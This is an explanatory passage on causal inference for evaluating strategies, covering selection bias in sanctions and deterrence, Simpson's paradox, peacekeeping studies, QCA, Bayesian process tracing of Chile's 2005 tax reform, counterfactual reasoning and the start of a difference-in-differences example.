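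Even if everyone agreed on the labels, the list would leave out some of the most effective sanctions. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems* explains that a country that expects to suffer badly from sanctions may give in before anyone imposes them. In an invented example, a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. The target gives in to the threat in 40 of them. The government imposes sanctions in the other 60, and 12 of those targets concede. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 20%, although targets conceded in 52% of all the disputes. The 52% doesn't measure the effect of threatening and imposing sanctions either, because some of those targets would have conceded anyway.

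### Why strong commitments can look weak

Scholars of deterrence have argued for years about how often a threat stops an attack once a crisis has begun, and some believe there are almost no clear successes. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) argues that these crises are a selected set, because states choose whether to start them. If a powerful country obviously cares about an ally, most potential attackers leave the ally alone. The few that challenge anyway are unusually determined, so they are the least likely to back down, even though the defender's threat is highly credible.

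Suppose a defender has one ally that it plainly values and one that it seems to neglect. Each has 100 potential attackers, 80 of them opportunists and 20 determined. The opportunists never challenge the valued ally, but all 100 attackers challenge the neglected one. The defender surprises them by threatening war, and most of the opportunists withdraw.

| | Valued ally | Neglected ally |
|---|---|---|
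| Never challenge | 80 | 0 |
| Challenge, then back down after a threat | 5 | 62 |
| Attack | 15 | 38 |
| Success rate of threats made in a crisis | 25% (5 of 20) | 62% (62 of 100) |

The valued ally suffers 15 attacks and the neglected one 38, yet a researcher with only the records of crises would conclude that threats work better on behalf of neglected allies. Most of the benefit of a strong commitment comes from the 80 challenges that never happened, which don't appear in those records.

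Fearon's earlier paper, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), reanalysed a well-known set of deterrence cases and found support for hypotheses from a similar model. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built the states' choices directly into their statistical model, which correctly predicted over 93% of crisis outcomes. They also found that a factor such as military strength need not steadily raise or steadily lower the chance of success, although earlier statistical studies had assumed it would. A good fit to past crises is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of new ones, but this work at least makes explicit why some crises happen and others do not.

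### Strategies kept for hard cases

People often choose a strategy because of the situation they are in. Doctors operate on the sickest patients, and a government that puts foreign firms on a trade blacklist picks firms that already differ from the ones it leaves alone. The difficulty of the situation is a confounder because it affects both the choice of strategy and the outcome.

Suppose 200 organisations face a problem that is hard for half of them and easy for the rest. Many of the organisations that find it hard use the strategy, but few of the others do.

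| | Strategy used | Strategy not used |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) |
| Easy cases | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) |
| All cases | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | 68 of 100 succeed (68%) |

The strategy raises the success rate in both hard and easy cases, yet the organisations that used it did worse overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises because 80% of the organisations that used the strategy had hard cases, compared with 20% of those that did not use it.

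To correct for this, an evaluator can compare the success rate if all 200 organisations had used the strategy with the rate if none had. If all had used it, 40 of the 100 hard cases and 90 of the 100 easy ones would have succeeded, which is 65% overall. If none had, 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones would have succeeded, which is 50%. The strategy therefore raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, although it appears to lower it by 18 points in the raw comparison.

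This correction works only if recorded difficulty is the only thing that influenced both the choice of strategy and the outcome. If organisations used the strategy in the hardest of the hard cases, it helps by more than 15 points. If they used it where they already saw signs of improvement, it helps by less. The evaluator also has to measure difficulty as it was before the strategy began, because it is tempting to call a case easy after it has gone well.

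With few cases, even a well-measured confounder is hard to adjust for. If the table had ten cases in the same proportions, only one hard case would go without the strategy and only one easy case would get it. The hard cases that got the strategy could then be compared with only one that didn't.

If fighting resumes more often in countries with peacekeepers, the peacekeepers may be failing, or they may have gone to the most dangerous places. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, therefore first studied where missions go after civil wars. Missions with the warring parties' consent tended to go to the more difficult cases, and were more likely where government and rebels had fought to a stalemate. She then compared how long peace lasted with and without peacekeepers, adjusting for factors that might affect both whether they were sent and how hard it was to keep the peace. One such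 factor was the death toll, since peace is harder to maintain after a deadlier war. She found that peacekeeping made peace more durable.

Selection could also bias the result in the opposite direction. According to Inkstick, at least one party to the conflict, often the government, usually invites the peacekeepers, and it may do so because it already expects violence to fall. Fortna's adjustment removes this bias only to the extent that the factors she measured reflect such expectations.

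*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) uses more detailed data on where peacekeepers were stationed in Africa and when conflicts occurred nearby. Conflict became less likely after peacekeepers arrived, and the reduction lasted. But deaths from conflict rose in the long run as the missions gradually withdrew. A study that stopped before the withdrawal would have given a more favourable picture, much as Hirschman's figures did for Chile.

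### Questions outside the range of the data

The correction for difficulty was possible because some hard cases went without the strategy and some easy cases used it. If every hard case had used it and no easy case had, two cells of the table would be empty. A statistical program might still produce an estimate, but the figure would come from the program's assumptions about the empty cells.

King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, developed a way to check whether an estimate relies on extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the observed cases. If UN missions have gone only to civil wars that lasted between five and 15 years, a researcher can estimate how a mission would have worked after an eight-year war by interpolating between slightly shorter and slightly longer wars. For a one-year war she has to extrapolate, and a straight line and a curve that both fit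 the observed wars may give very different estimates.

With two characteristics, such as length and death toll, each war is a point on a chart. A rubber band stretched around all the points encloses their convex hull. To apply the test, the researcher takes an actual war, changes only whether the UN sent a mission, and checks whether this imaginary case lies inside the hull of the real ones. If it lies outside, estimating its outcome requires extrapolation. The test works with any number of characteristics. King and Zeng's companion paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proves that the farther a question lies from the data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of statistical model.

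King and Zeng applied the test to a study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis of 124 civil wars since the Second World War. For each war, they asked what would have happened if the UN had made the opposite choice about a mission, and none of these counterfactuals lay inside the hull. They also added one term to the study's statistical model so that the effect of a mission could vary with the length of the war. The new model fitted the data about as well as the old one but gave very different estimates of what missions had achieved. Researchers could therefore learn little from these data about whether the missions had succeeded or failed without relying on assumptions.

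The test is especially hard to pass with few cases. The hull needs at least one more point than there are characteristics to enclose any space, so it takes three points to enclose an area on a flat chart and four to enclose a volume. If an evaluator describes six embargoes by ten characteristics, the hull has no volume, and nearly every counterfactual she could ask about lies outside it. Recording fewer characteristics would make the test easier to pass, but she might then leave out a confounder, which can make an estimate wrong even when the counterfactual lies inside the hull.

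### What a small comparison can still do

Small comparisons go wrong partly because researchers look for a factor that is always present when the outcome occurs. Sekhon recommends comparing probabilities instead, and illustrates this with a second example from Geddes. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and concluded that foreign threats and defeats contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries whose rural societies resembled those in Skocpol's theory. Only one of their eight serious military defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within 20 years, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without such a defeat. Geddes thought this cast doubt on Skocpol's claim.

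Sekhon pointed out that revolutions are rare everywhere, so the question is whether they are more common after a defeat. A revolution followed one in eight defeats. He also divided the countries' histories into 20-year blocks and found a revolution in about one in 18 of the blocks without a defeat, or one in 34 when he included more countries. The evidence that seemed to count against Skocpol may therefore support a weaker version of her claim, that a threat makes revolution more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

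The support is slight, however. Even if defeats had no effect and the chance of revolution were always one in 18, there would be at least one revolution in eight periods 37% of the time. If the chance were one in 34, this would happen 21% of the time. Sekhon also notes that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, which would be another case of confounding.

Another response is qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed to allow for interacting causes and for several routes to the same outcome. The researcher records whether each condition is present in each case and lists the combinations that led to the outcome. She then simplifies the list. If the law passed after a campaign and a scandal under both left-wing and right-wing governments, she drops the party in power. The result might be that a law passes after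 a campaign together with a scandal, or after a court ruling. QCA can therefore account for both the scandal and the court in country D, which Mill's simpler methods cannot do.

But the number of possible combinations doubles with every added condition. Six conditions give 64 combinations, so a study of 15 countries leaves at least 49 of them empty. To simplify further, the researcher has to assume what would have happened in combinations that no country has had. Chance and recording errors also remain a problem. She can accept a combination that leads to the outcome in most of its cases rather than all, but "most" means little when a combination has only two or three cases.

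Careful matching can make a comparison of two cases more credible, especially if the researcher picks the pair before looking at the outcomes. But Gisselquist observes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars often choose cases for practical reasons and build the comparison afterwards. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) tested different rules for choosing cases on simulated data and found that some led to valid conclusions much more reliably than others. If no single case is a close enough match, a researcher may be able to combine several into a synthetic control, a weighted mix that resembles the affected case before the strategy began.

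A few cases can also refute a sweeping claim. If one country passed the law without a campaign, and the historian has the facts right, then campaigns are not necessary for passing it. A researcher testing whether campaigns are necessary can safely study only the countries that passed the law. Despite her criticism, Geddes thought close study of successes was an excellent way to find possible causes to test on other cases. Seawright values comparison for clarifying what counts as success and for suggesting why a cause has a larger effect in some places than in others.

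Many qualitative researchers now prefer to find out what caused a particular outcome through process tracing, in which they test rival explanations against evidence from inside the case.

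## What can evidence from inside a single case show?

Process tracing doesn't require a second country or campaign for comparison, because the evidence comes from the steps between the strategy and the outcome. Similarly, a doctor with a puzzling patient may order another test instead of looking for a second patient with the same symptoms.

### From rival explanations to traces

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Her question can illustrate the method.

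The researcher begins by stating the rival explanations. *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2015) lists three from Tannenwald's research on why American leaders did not use nuclear weapons: they feared retaliation, the weapons had little military use, or a moral taboo held them back.

She then works out what each explanation predicts about the steps in between. If leaders feared retaliation, they should have discussed it during crises. If the weapons had little use, generals should have reported a lack of suitable targets. If there was a taboo, officials who wanted to use the bomb should have complained that public horror ruled it out.

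Tannenwald next looked for those traces in official documents, memoirs and biographies. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that this work depends on careful description. Tannenwald had to show that people reacted with horror to the use of the bomb in 1945, establish how widespread the reaction was, and show that it amounted to a taboo before she could ask whether the taboo restrained anyone.

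Finally, the researcher becomes more confident in explanations that made the evidence likely and less confident in those that made it unlikely. If every explanation predicts a piece of evidence equally well, finding it gives her no reason to prefer one over another, even if it fits her favourite well.

### Van Evera's four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four tests. Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead from a blow to the head. The prime suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable for information about the race. Holmes works out that Straker took the horse himself, intending to injure it, and that it killed him with a kick.

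- **A straw-in-the-wind test** shifts confidence slightly, whichever way it comes out. Straker had a bill in his pocket for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about. He may have needed money, which would be a motive for fixing the race, but the bill proves little.
- **A hoop test** is one that a true explanation should pass, so failing it counts heavily against the explanation and passing it counts little in favour. Simpson carried a possible murder weapon. That keeps him under suspicion, but many innocent people own heavy sticks.
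- **A smoking-gun test** is one that a false explanation would rarely pass, so passing it counts heavily in favour and failing it counts little against. Someone drugged the stable boy with opium in his curried mutton. The maid had brought the dish from Straker's house, so the plot must have started there.
- **A doubly decisive test** is one that a true explanation should pass and a false one would rarely pass, so either result counts heavily. A clear film of a robbery, for example, identifies the robber and clears everyone else. Such tests are rare in social science, though several weaker tests can add up to one.

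### The tests on a single scale

Early accounts of these tests described some results as conclusive. In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs express this as probabilities. A true explanation would have a 100% chance of passing its hoop test, and a false one would have no chance of passing a smoking-gun test. Real evidence is less conclusive, because diaries go missing and witnesses lie.

Every test therefore involves two probabilities, the chance of finding the clue if the explanation is true and the chance of finding it if the explanation is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio for finding the clue. The evaluator calculates the ratio for not finding it in the same way, using the two chances of not finding it. In the table below, which uses invented figures, she starts with 25% confidence in the explanation.

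| Test | Chance of the clue if true | Chance of the clue if false | Confidence if she finds it | Confidence if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 35% | 4% |
| Smoking-gun | 30% | 3% | 77% | 19% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 3% | 91% | 2% |

The four tests are regions on a continuous scale, and scholars disagree about where the borders lie. Fairfield and Charman discuss a textbook example of a smoking gun that appears 20% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% if it is false. They consider this ratio of 4 too weak to count as a smoking gun, and suggest a ratio of about 1,000 for decisive evidence. By that standard, the smoking gun in the table, with a ratio of 10, is also weak.

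An evaluator usually combines several tests. Suppose a country passes a law after a campaign. Either the campaign won over the minister who introduced the law, or she would have introduced it anyway. The evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the campaign won her over, which is odds of 1 to 3.

She first checks the minister's diary for a meeting with campaigners before the minister drafted the law. There is a 95% chance that the diary shows one if the campaign won the minister over, and still a 60% chance if it did not, because ministers meet many groups. She finds a meeting, so the likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6. This raises the odds to about 1.6 to 3 and the probability to 35%.

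The evaluator then searches for a private letter, written before the vote, in which the minister tells a colleague that the campaign changed her mind. If the campaign did change the minister's mind, the evaluator would find such a letter 30% of the time, since few ministers write such things down. If it did not, she would find one 3% of the time, perhaps because the minister was flattering a colleague who supported the campaign. If she finds the letter, the odds rise tenfold to about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. If she does not, the odds are multiplied by 70/97, or 0.72, and the probability falls only to about 28%.

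The starting probability matters as much as the tests. Humphreys and Jacobs point out that if nearly everyone near a murder is innocent, most people seen holding a smoking gun will be innocent too. If a smoking gun is 10 times as likely to be found when an explanation is true as when it is false, finding one raises a probability of 1% to only 9%. Failing a hoop test may also barely weaken a well-established explanation. If a clue appears 90% of the time when the explanation is true and 50% when it is false, failing to find it lowers a probability of 75% to 38%, but a probability of 99% only to 95%.

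### How Chile ended a tax break for shareholders

In 2005 Chile abolished a tax break for owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. A presidential campaign was under way, and the country's Catholic bishops had denounced inequality. The right-wing candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed it on the centre-left government of President Ricardo Lagos. Lagos challenged Lavín's side to stop talking and help him abolish the tax break within 24 hours. The right, which had a majority in the senate and had long defended the tax break, voted to end it.

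The political scientist Tasha Fairfield argued in 2013 that the challenge had forced the right to give in. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, tested this claim with explicit probabilities. They compared four explanations:

- **The appeal.** Lagos's appeal to fairness, in a tight race where inequality was a major issue, made the right fear losing votes.
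- **Institutions.** Chile's stable party system encouraged the two sides to cooperate.
- **Shareholders.** A reform in 1998 had closed the tax break to newcomers, and existing owners had been selling their shares, so the right's wealthy supporters no longer cared much about it.
- **The median voter.** Competition for votes generally pushes parties towards policies that benefit the voter in the middle, whatever the president says.

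The table shows six clues. The second column gives the probability of finding each clue if the appeal was the cause. The other columns give the likelihood ratio in favour of the appeal over each rival.

| Clue | Chance if the appeal was the cause | Ratio against institutions | Ratio against shareholders | Ratio against the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments had considered ending the tax break several times since 1990, but gave up because the right resisted | 20% | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
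| Lagos and a finance ministry official said the exchange with Lavín had forced the right to agree | 60% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A finance ministry source described failed talks with business after 2001 | 40% | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| An adviser to the right's legislators said they feared losing votes | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A newspaper close to the right reported that Lavín's advisers saw the proposal as a trap | 3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
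| A right-wing deputy said the right had accepted the reform to avoid harming its candidate | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 |

The failure of earlier attempts is strong evidence against the institutional explanation, because the institutions had not changed since then. It is weak evidence against the shareholder explanation, because the wealthy might have lost interest only recently. The adviser's remark about losing votes fits the median-voter explanation as well as it fits the appeal explanation, so the likelihood ratio between those two is 1.

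The deputy's statement is the best single clue. There was only a 5% chance of hearing it if the appeal was the cause, but it would have been far less likely under any rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman compare it with a clue from Tannenwald's research, in which a decision-maker who disagreed with the non-use of nuclear weapons explained that moral norms had prevented their use.

Multiplying each column gives ratios of about 4 quadrillion, 20 trillion and 330 billion in favour of the appeal. With equal starting probabilities of 25%, the appeal becomes almost certain. Fairfield and Charman also imagined a very sceptical reader who at first gives the appeal a 0.0003% chance. Even this reader would give it a 97% chance after the first four clues.

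These ratios are too large to take literally. They assume that exactly one of the four explanations is true, and the chance that the list leaves something out is surely much greater than one in 330 billion. Half of the 18 ratios are exactly 1,000, because Fairfield and Charman chose that figure to represent strong evidence.

They therefore repeated the calculation, dividing the larger ratios by 50 and reducing the ratio for the government's testimony to 2. Only a reader who started with odds of more than 10,000 to 1 against the appeal would then end up preferring the median-voter explanation. Their very sceptical reader starts at about 100,000 to 1 against the appeal and would still favour the median-voter explanation by about 9 to 1. For readers with less extreme starting views, the evidence strongly favours the appeal over these three rivals.

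### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Nobody has counted how often ministers write letters crediting a campaign, so an evaluator has to estimate such probabilities by judgement. Small probabilities are the hardest to judge and affect the result most. In the invented example, the letter had a 3% chance of appearing if the campaign had not won the minister over, which left the evaluator 84% confident that it had. She would have been 94% confident if that chance had been 1%, and 61% confident if it had been 10%.

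The Chilean study had a similar problem. In probability theory, the order in which a researcher considers the clues cannot change the answer, so Fairfield and Charman checked their figures by starting again with the deputy's statement. At first, some results differed by several orders of magnitude. Because they then adjusted the figures in both versions until the results agreed, the agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The exercise did, however, expose inconsistencies that an ordinary narrative would have hidden.

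Clues can also come from the same source. An adviser to President Lagos gave much the same account as Lagos himself, but Fairfield and Charman thought the adviser's account added little, because members of an administration discuss events with one another. If three people repeat one story and the evaluator treats each account as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, she gets a combined ratio of 1,000 when it should be close to 10.

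Fairfield and Charman accept that numbers for this kind of evidence are partly arbitrary, and that a full calculation may be impractical for more complicated cases. They see the main benefits of the calculation as training researchers' intuition and showing exactly where scholars disagree. A critic who thinks the deputy's statement deserves a likelihood ratio of 20 can substitute that figure and check whether the conclusion still holds. The evaluator can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities.

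### Choosing the test after seeing the clue

In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the murder suspect Simpson is a timid man. Collier notes that if a timid man could never have struck such a savage blow, the case against Simpson fails a hoop test and he is innocent. If a timid man was merely unlikely to have struck it, Simpson's timidity is only a straw in the wind, which weakens the case against him without ruling him out. A researcher who has already seen the clue may choose whichever assumption suits her theory.

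Fairfield graded her own clues differently in 2013 and 2017. In her 2013 article, she treated the government's testimony as strong support for her explanation and the failed attempts to end the tax break as weak support. In the 2017 analysis, the testimony was the weakest clue overall, and most of the ratios for the failed attempts were in the hundreds or more. The later grading is easier to defend because it compares the appeal with specific rivals instead of asking vaguely whether the appeal mattered. But someone who had read only the 2013 article would not have known that the weights could change so much.

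How likely a clue was under each explanation does not depend on when someone found it. A researcher can therefore legitimately develop an explanation from one clue and test it on others from the same case. If a new explanation emerges halfway through, Fairfield and Charman recommend adding it to the list and starting the calculation again. The danger is that hindsight bias can distort the researcher's judgement. The best protection is to settle on the tests before gathering the evidence.

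### When two explanations are both true

Most calculations of this kind assume that only one explanation can be true, so evidence for one counts against the others. But an outcome may depend on several causes at once. *Qualitative Inference from Causal Models* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2017) gives the example of a vote that passes two to one and therefore needs both supporters.

The political scientist Sherry Zaks made this criticism of process tracing in 2017. Collier accepts it in a 2019 addendum, explaining that Zaks describes four relationships between rival explanations and that mutual exclusion is only one of them. He thinks process-tracing tests are far more valuable when researchers consider all four.

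Suppose a law followed both a campaign and a scandal, and an evaluator thinks each is equally likely to have been the only cause. She then finds the minister's letter about the campaign, which she would be 10 times as likely to find if the campaign was the cause than if the scandal was. The probability that the scandal was the cause falls from 50% to 9%.

Suppose she adds the possibility that both were needed, and gives each of the three explanations a one-third chance. The letter is just as likely if both were needed as if only the campaign was. Finding it raises the probability that the campaign mattered from 67% to 95%, but lowers the probability that the scandal mattered only from 67% to 52%. If she had left out the combination, she would have dismissed the scandal because of a letter that is only weak evidence against it.

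Fairfield and Charman recommend treating such combinations as separate explanations. For example, some Latin American presidents adopted free-market reforms after promising voters the opposite, and they may have done so for the public good or to enrich themselves. Fairfield and Charman suggest five explanations, from mainly one motive to mainly the other, with three mixtures in between. This solves the logical problem, but the evaluator then needs clues to distinguish "mostly the public good" from "both equally", and such clues may not exist.

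In the Chilean case, the wealthy may have cared less about the tax break by 2005, which would have made it easier for the right to give in to Lagos. Fairfield and Charman mention this possibility but exclude it by assumption. Their evidence therefore better supports the claim that the appeal mattered than the claim that nothing else did.

### Interested witnesses and missing files

People who took part in a campaign, founded an AI laboratory or sponsored an AI law often have a reason to exaggerate its influence. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat the fact that a witness made a statement as the evidence, and ask how likely the witness would be to make it if each explanation were true.

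Lagos had a motive to claim credit whether or not he deserved it, so his testimony has a ratio of only 10. The deputy gained nothing by admitting that an opponent had cornered the right, so the ratios for that statement are around 1,000. Another right-wing deputy said that Lavín had agreed with the proposal and the right had supported him. That statement is about equally likely under all four explanations, so its ratio is about 1 and it doesn't help choose between them. But even an embarrassing admission can be self-serving. A politician may prefer saying that an election left the party no choice to admitting that its wealthy supporters had stopped caring.

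A missing record is hard to interpret because the event may have happened without leaving a trace. The evaluator can include this uncertainty in her probabilities. In the earlier example, a diary without a meeting would have lowered the chance that the campaign won the minister over from 25% to 4%. If half of the diary's pages are missing at random, the chance of finding a record of a meeting is 47.5% if it did and 30% if it did not. Finding no record then lowers the probability only to 20%, so the hoop test has become a straw-in-the-wind test.

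The calculation changes again if someone deliberately removed pages. A minister who wanted to hide the campaign's influence might have destroyed the record of the meeting, so a gap on the relevant dates could even be evidence of that influence. The evaluator needs to know who kept the files and why some are missing.

The absence of evidence is informative when there was good reason to expect that evidence. In "Silver Blaze", the dog that was presumably guarding the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the person who took the horse. Similarly, Fairfield had interviewed many people in the finance ministry, who spoke freely about matters that were not public. If earlier governments had never tried to end the tax break, she would probably have found out.

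### What the steps in between can prove

Even a complete record of events would not show what would have happened otherwise. Humphreys and Jacobs emphasise that this applies to each small step as much as to the whole story. A minister's diary may show that she met campaigners on Monday and began drafting on Tuesday, but not what she would have done on Tuesday without the meeting.

Each event in a chain can also cause the next without the first causing the last. Humphreys and Jacobs use a well-known example from philosophy, in which a boulder rolls down a hill towards you and you duck. The boulder made you duck, and ducking saved your life, but the boulder did not save your life. Similarly, a campaign might provoke a counter-campaign that the law's supporters then have to work hard to defeat. The law might have passed more easily if nobody had campaigned.

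Some causes leave no chain of events to trace. In *Romeo and Juliet*, plague keeps Friar John in quarantine, so he never delivers the letter explaining that Juliet is alive, and Romeo kills himself. The plague helps cause his death through a delivery that does not happen. Successful deterrence may also leave very little to trace.

Even when the chain is clear, observing a step in the middle may add little. Suppose researchers know from many similar countries that a law passes 60% of the time with a campaign and 30% of the time without one. One country had a campaign and the law passed. By the same reasoning as for the drug that may have killed Ann, the probability that the law passed because of the campaign is between 50% and 100%.

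Now suppose campaigns can work only by persuading a minister to sponsor the law. A minister does so 80% of the time with a campaign and 20% without. The law passes 70% of the time with a sponsor and 20% without, which is consistent with the overall pass rates of 60% with a campaign and 30% without. The researchers check the records and find that a minister sponsored this law.

The campaign made the difference only if no minister would have sponsored the law without it and the law would have failed without a sponsor. The probability of the first condition is at least 75% (1 − 20/80), and that of the second is at least 71% (1 − 20/70). If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is at least 54%. Finding the crucial step has narrowed the range from 50–100% to 54–100%.

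If we also assume that campaigns never put ministers off and sponsors never harm a law's chances, the lower limits become exact. The probability that the campaign made the difference is 50% before anyone checks for a sponsor, 54% if there was one, and zero if there was not. Finding the sponsor is therefore like passing a hoop test. Dividing the story into smaller steps does not remove the doubt, because every link between them has to hold. If each of ten links independently has a 95% chance of depending on the one before, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of holding.

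Evidence about what would have happened otherwise can be more useful than a record of the steps. In Chile, the right had repeatedly defended the tax break before Lagos's appeal, which suggests how it might have behaved in 2005 without that appeal. The minister's private letter also helps because she wrote in it that she had intended to do something else.

### From a contribution to a net effect

An evaluator who concludes that the campaign probably won over the minister has shown that it probably contributed to the law, but has not measured the campaign's net effect. That also depends on whether a similar law would have passed later anyway and on what the campaign cost.

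The Chilean case leaves similar questions open. The tax break was already closed to new beneficiaries and shrinking as people sold their shares. The revenue gained by abolishing it in 2005 therefore depends on how much the remaining owners would have saved in later years, and on whether another government would soon have ended it anyway. None of the six clues resolves either question. Fairfield and Charman also tested an explanation that combines Lagos's appeal with a tight election and public anger about inequality, so their test does not show how much the appeal itself contributed.

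If process tracing shows that a strategy played no part in an outcome, the evaluator knows that its effect on that outcome was zero and can stop there. If the strategy did play a part, she still has to estimate what would have happened under a specific baseline.

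## How can we estimate what would have happened otherwise?

Once a strategy has gone ahead, an evaluator can only estimate the outcome under a baseline. She can reason from historical facts, build a comparison from cases the strategy did not affect, model the mechanism behind the outcome, or use forecasts made before the decision. The assumptions behind some of these methods are much easier to check than those behind others.

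### Historical thought experiments

In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) argues that anyone who names the cause of a single event must either imagine what would have happened without that cause or find other real cases to compare it with. His argument also applies to the many historians who refuse to discuss what might have been.

One of Fearon's examples is Stephen Van Evera's argument that the "cult of the offensive" was a major cause of the First World War. This was the belief among European leaders before 1914 that whoever attacked first would gain a great advantage. Van Evera imagined the same crisis with leaders who understood how strong defenders were. They would have felt less pressure to mobilise first and would have had more time to correct mistakes, so the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small.

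This argument combines facts about 1914 with a general principle, that leaders act sensibly on what they believe. A critic can challenge the facts, the principle, or the imagined world itself. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the imagined world, arguing that the great powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, their threats on behalf of those allies would have been less believable, which might have made smaller wars more likely.

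Sagan was disputing what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called "cotenability". An imagined change is cotenable with the other facts in an argument if those facts could still have been true after the change. Suppose an evaluator imagines that a government never imposed an embargo but kept its military spending the same. Perhaps only a different president would have rejected the embargo, and that president would also have cut military spending. In that case, removing the embargo changes the spending too, and she can't attribute any difference in outcome to the embargo alone.

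Fearon expects small changes, such as a single policy decision, to meet this condition more easily than large ones, such as the absence of nationalism. Records often show that leaders seriously considered another option. If a town council approved a levee by one vote, an evaluator can imagine one councillor voting the other way while keeping the river and the budget the same.

The imagined change doesn't have to be one that could have happened. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what railways had contributed to American growth by imagining the nineteenth century without them. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to speculating about whether Americans would then have invented the petrol engine sooner. He argued that a theory good enough to answer that would probably also show that railways had to appear when they did. Fearon replies that a cause can be inevitable and still have effects.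 His test is whether removing the railways would have changed other things that influenced growth.

Very small changes have a different drawback, which Fearon discusses as the problem of Cleopatra's nose. Pascal suggested that if her nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and history would have gone differently. The First World War might then never have happened, but it would be odd to call her nose a cause of it. Fearon suggests that a cause should make the outcome more likely than the many other possible outcomes, and her nose did not make that war more likely than any other future.

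In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments:

- **Clarity.** The author states what is different in the imagined world and which outcome it affects.
- **Logical consistency.** The steps follow from one another and are cotenable with the imagined change.
- **Historical consistency.** The author alters as few known facts as possible, which they call the minimal-rewrite rule.
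- **Theoretical consistency.** The steps agree with well-established theories.
- **Statistical consistency.** The steps also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- **Projectability.** The same reasoning predicts something else that people can observe.

The best chance of testing a claim about what would have happened otherwise comes from its projectability, meaning whether it implies other facts that an evaluator can check. If an embargo slowed a country's arms industry by cutting off foreign machine tools, then factories that used domestic tools should have kept up their output, and an evaluator can look up whether they did.

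The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow thought many of the criteria social scientists had proposed for judging counterfactuals were too restrictive. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), he argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence. Requiring agreement with established theory can exclude outcomes that were possible, because events often surprise theorists.

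### What experts bring to the exercise

In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives had expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms to go so far. After the Soviet Union collapsed, conservatives said that President Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said that the Soviet economy would have crumbled anyway. Both sides were making claims about what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, and their claims matched their politics.

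In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked experts on history and world politics to judge how easily certain events could have turned out differently. Experts who believed in a general law, such as that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, tended to reject scenarios that would have undermined it. For example, they were less willing to accept that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had nearly ended in war. This tendency was stronger among experts who disliked leaving questions unresolved.

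If there is good evidence for a theory, it is reasonable to use it to estimate what would have happened otherwise. But the estimate can't serve as further evidence for the same theory. If an evaluator assumes that the enemy would have been stronger without the embargo because she believes embargoes work, her assumption is not evidence that they do.

Tetlock and Lebow also found an error in the opposite direction. They asked experts how likely the missile crisis had been, at various points, to end more violently than it did. Some experts first considered the violent endings in detail, such as fighting that stayed near Cuba, fighting that spread, and the use of nuclear weapons. These experts rated violence as more likely, and their probabilities for all the possible endings could add up to more than 100%. As an invented example, an expert might give "some kind of fighting" a 20% chance, but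 rate three kinds of fighting separately at 10%, 9% and 8%, a total of 27%.

Vivid detail is a poor reason to believe a counterfactual. This matters for judging strategies because, as the political scientist Jack Levy notes, political leaders defend their policies by stressing the disasters they say other choices would have brought. An evaluator can ask for the probability of the whole disaster and of each of its parts, and can consult people with rival theories. If the probabilities are inconsistent, she knows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

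### Comparing changes instead of levels

If the strategy did not affect some cases, an evaluator can use them to estimate what would have happened without it. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

A famous example is *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. Card and Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after the rise. The table shows the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-timer as half a worker.

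| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
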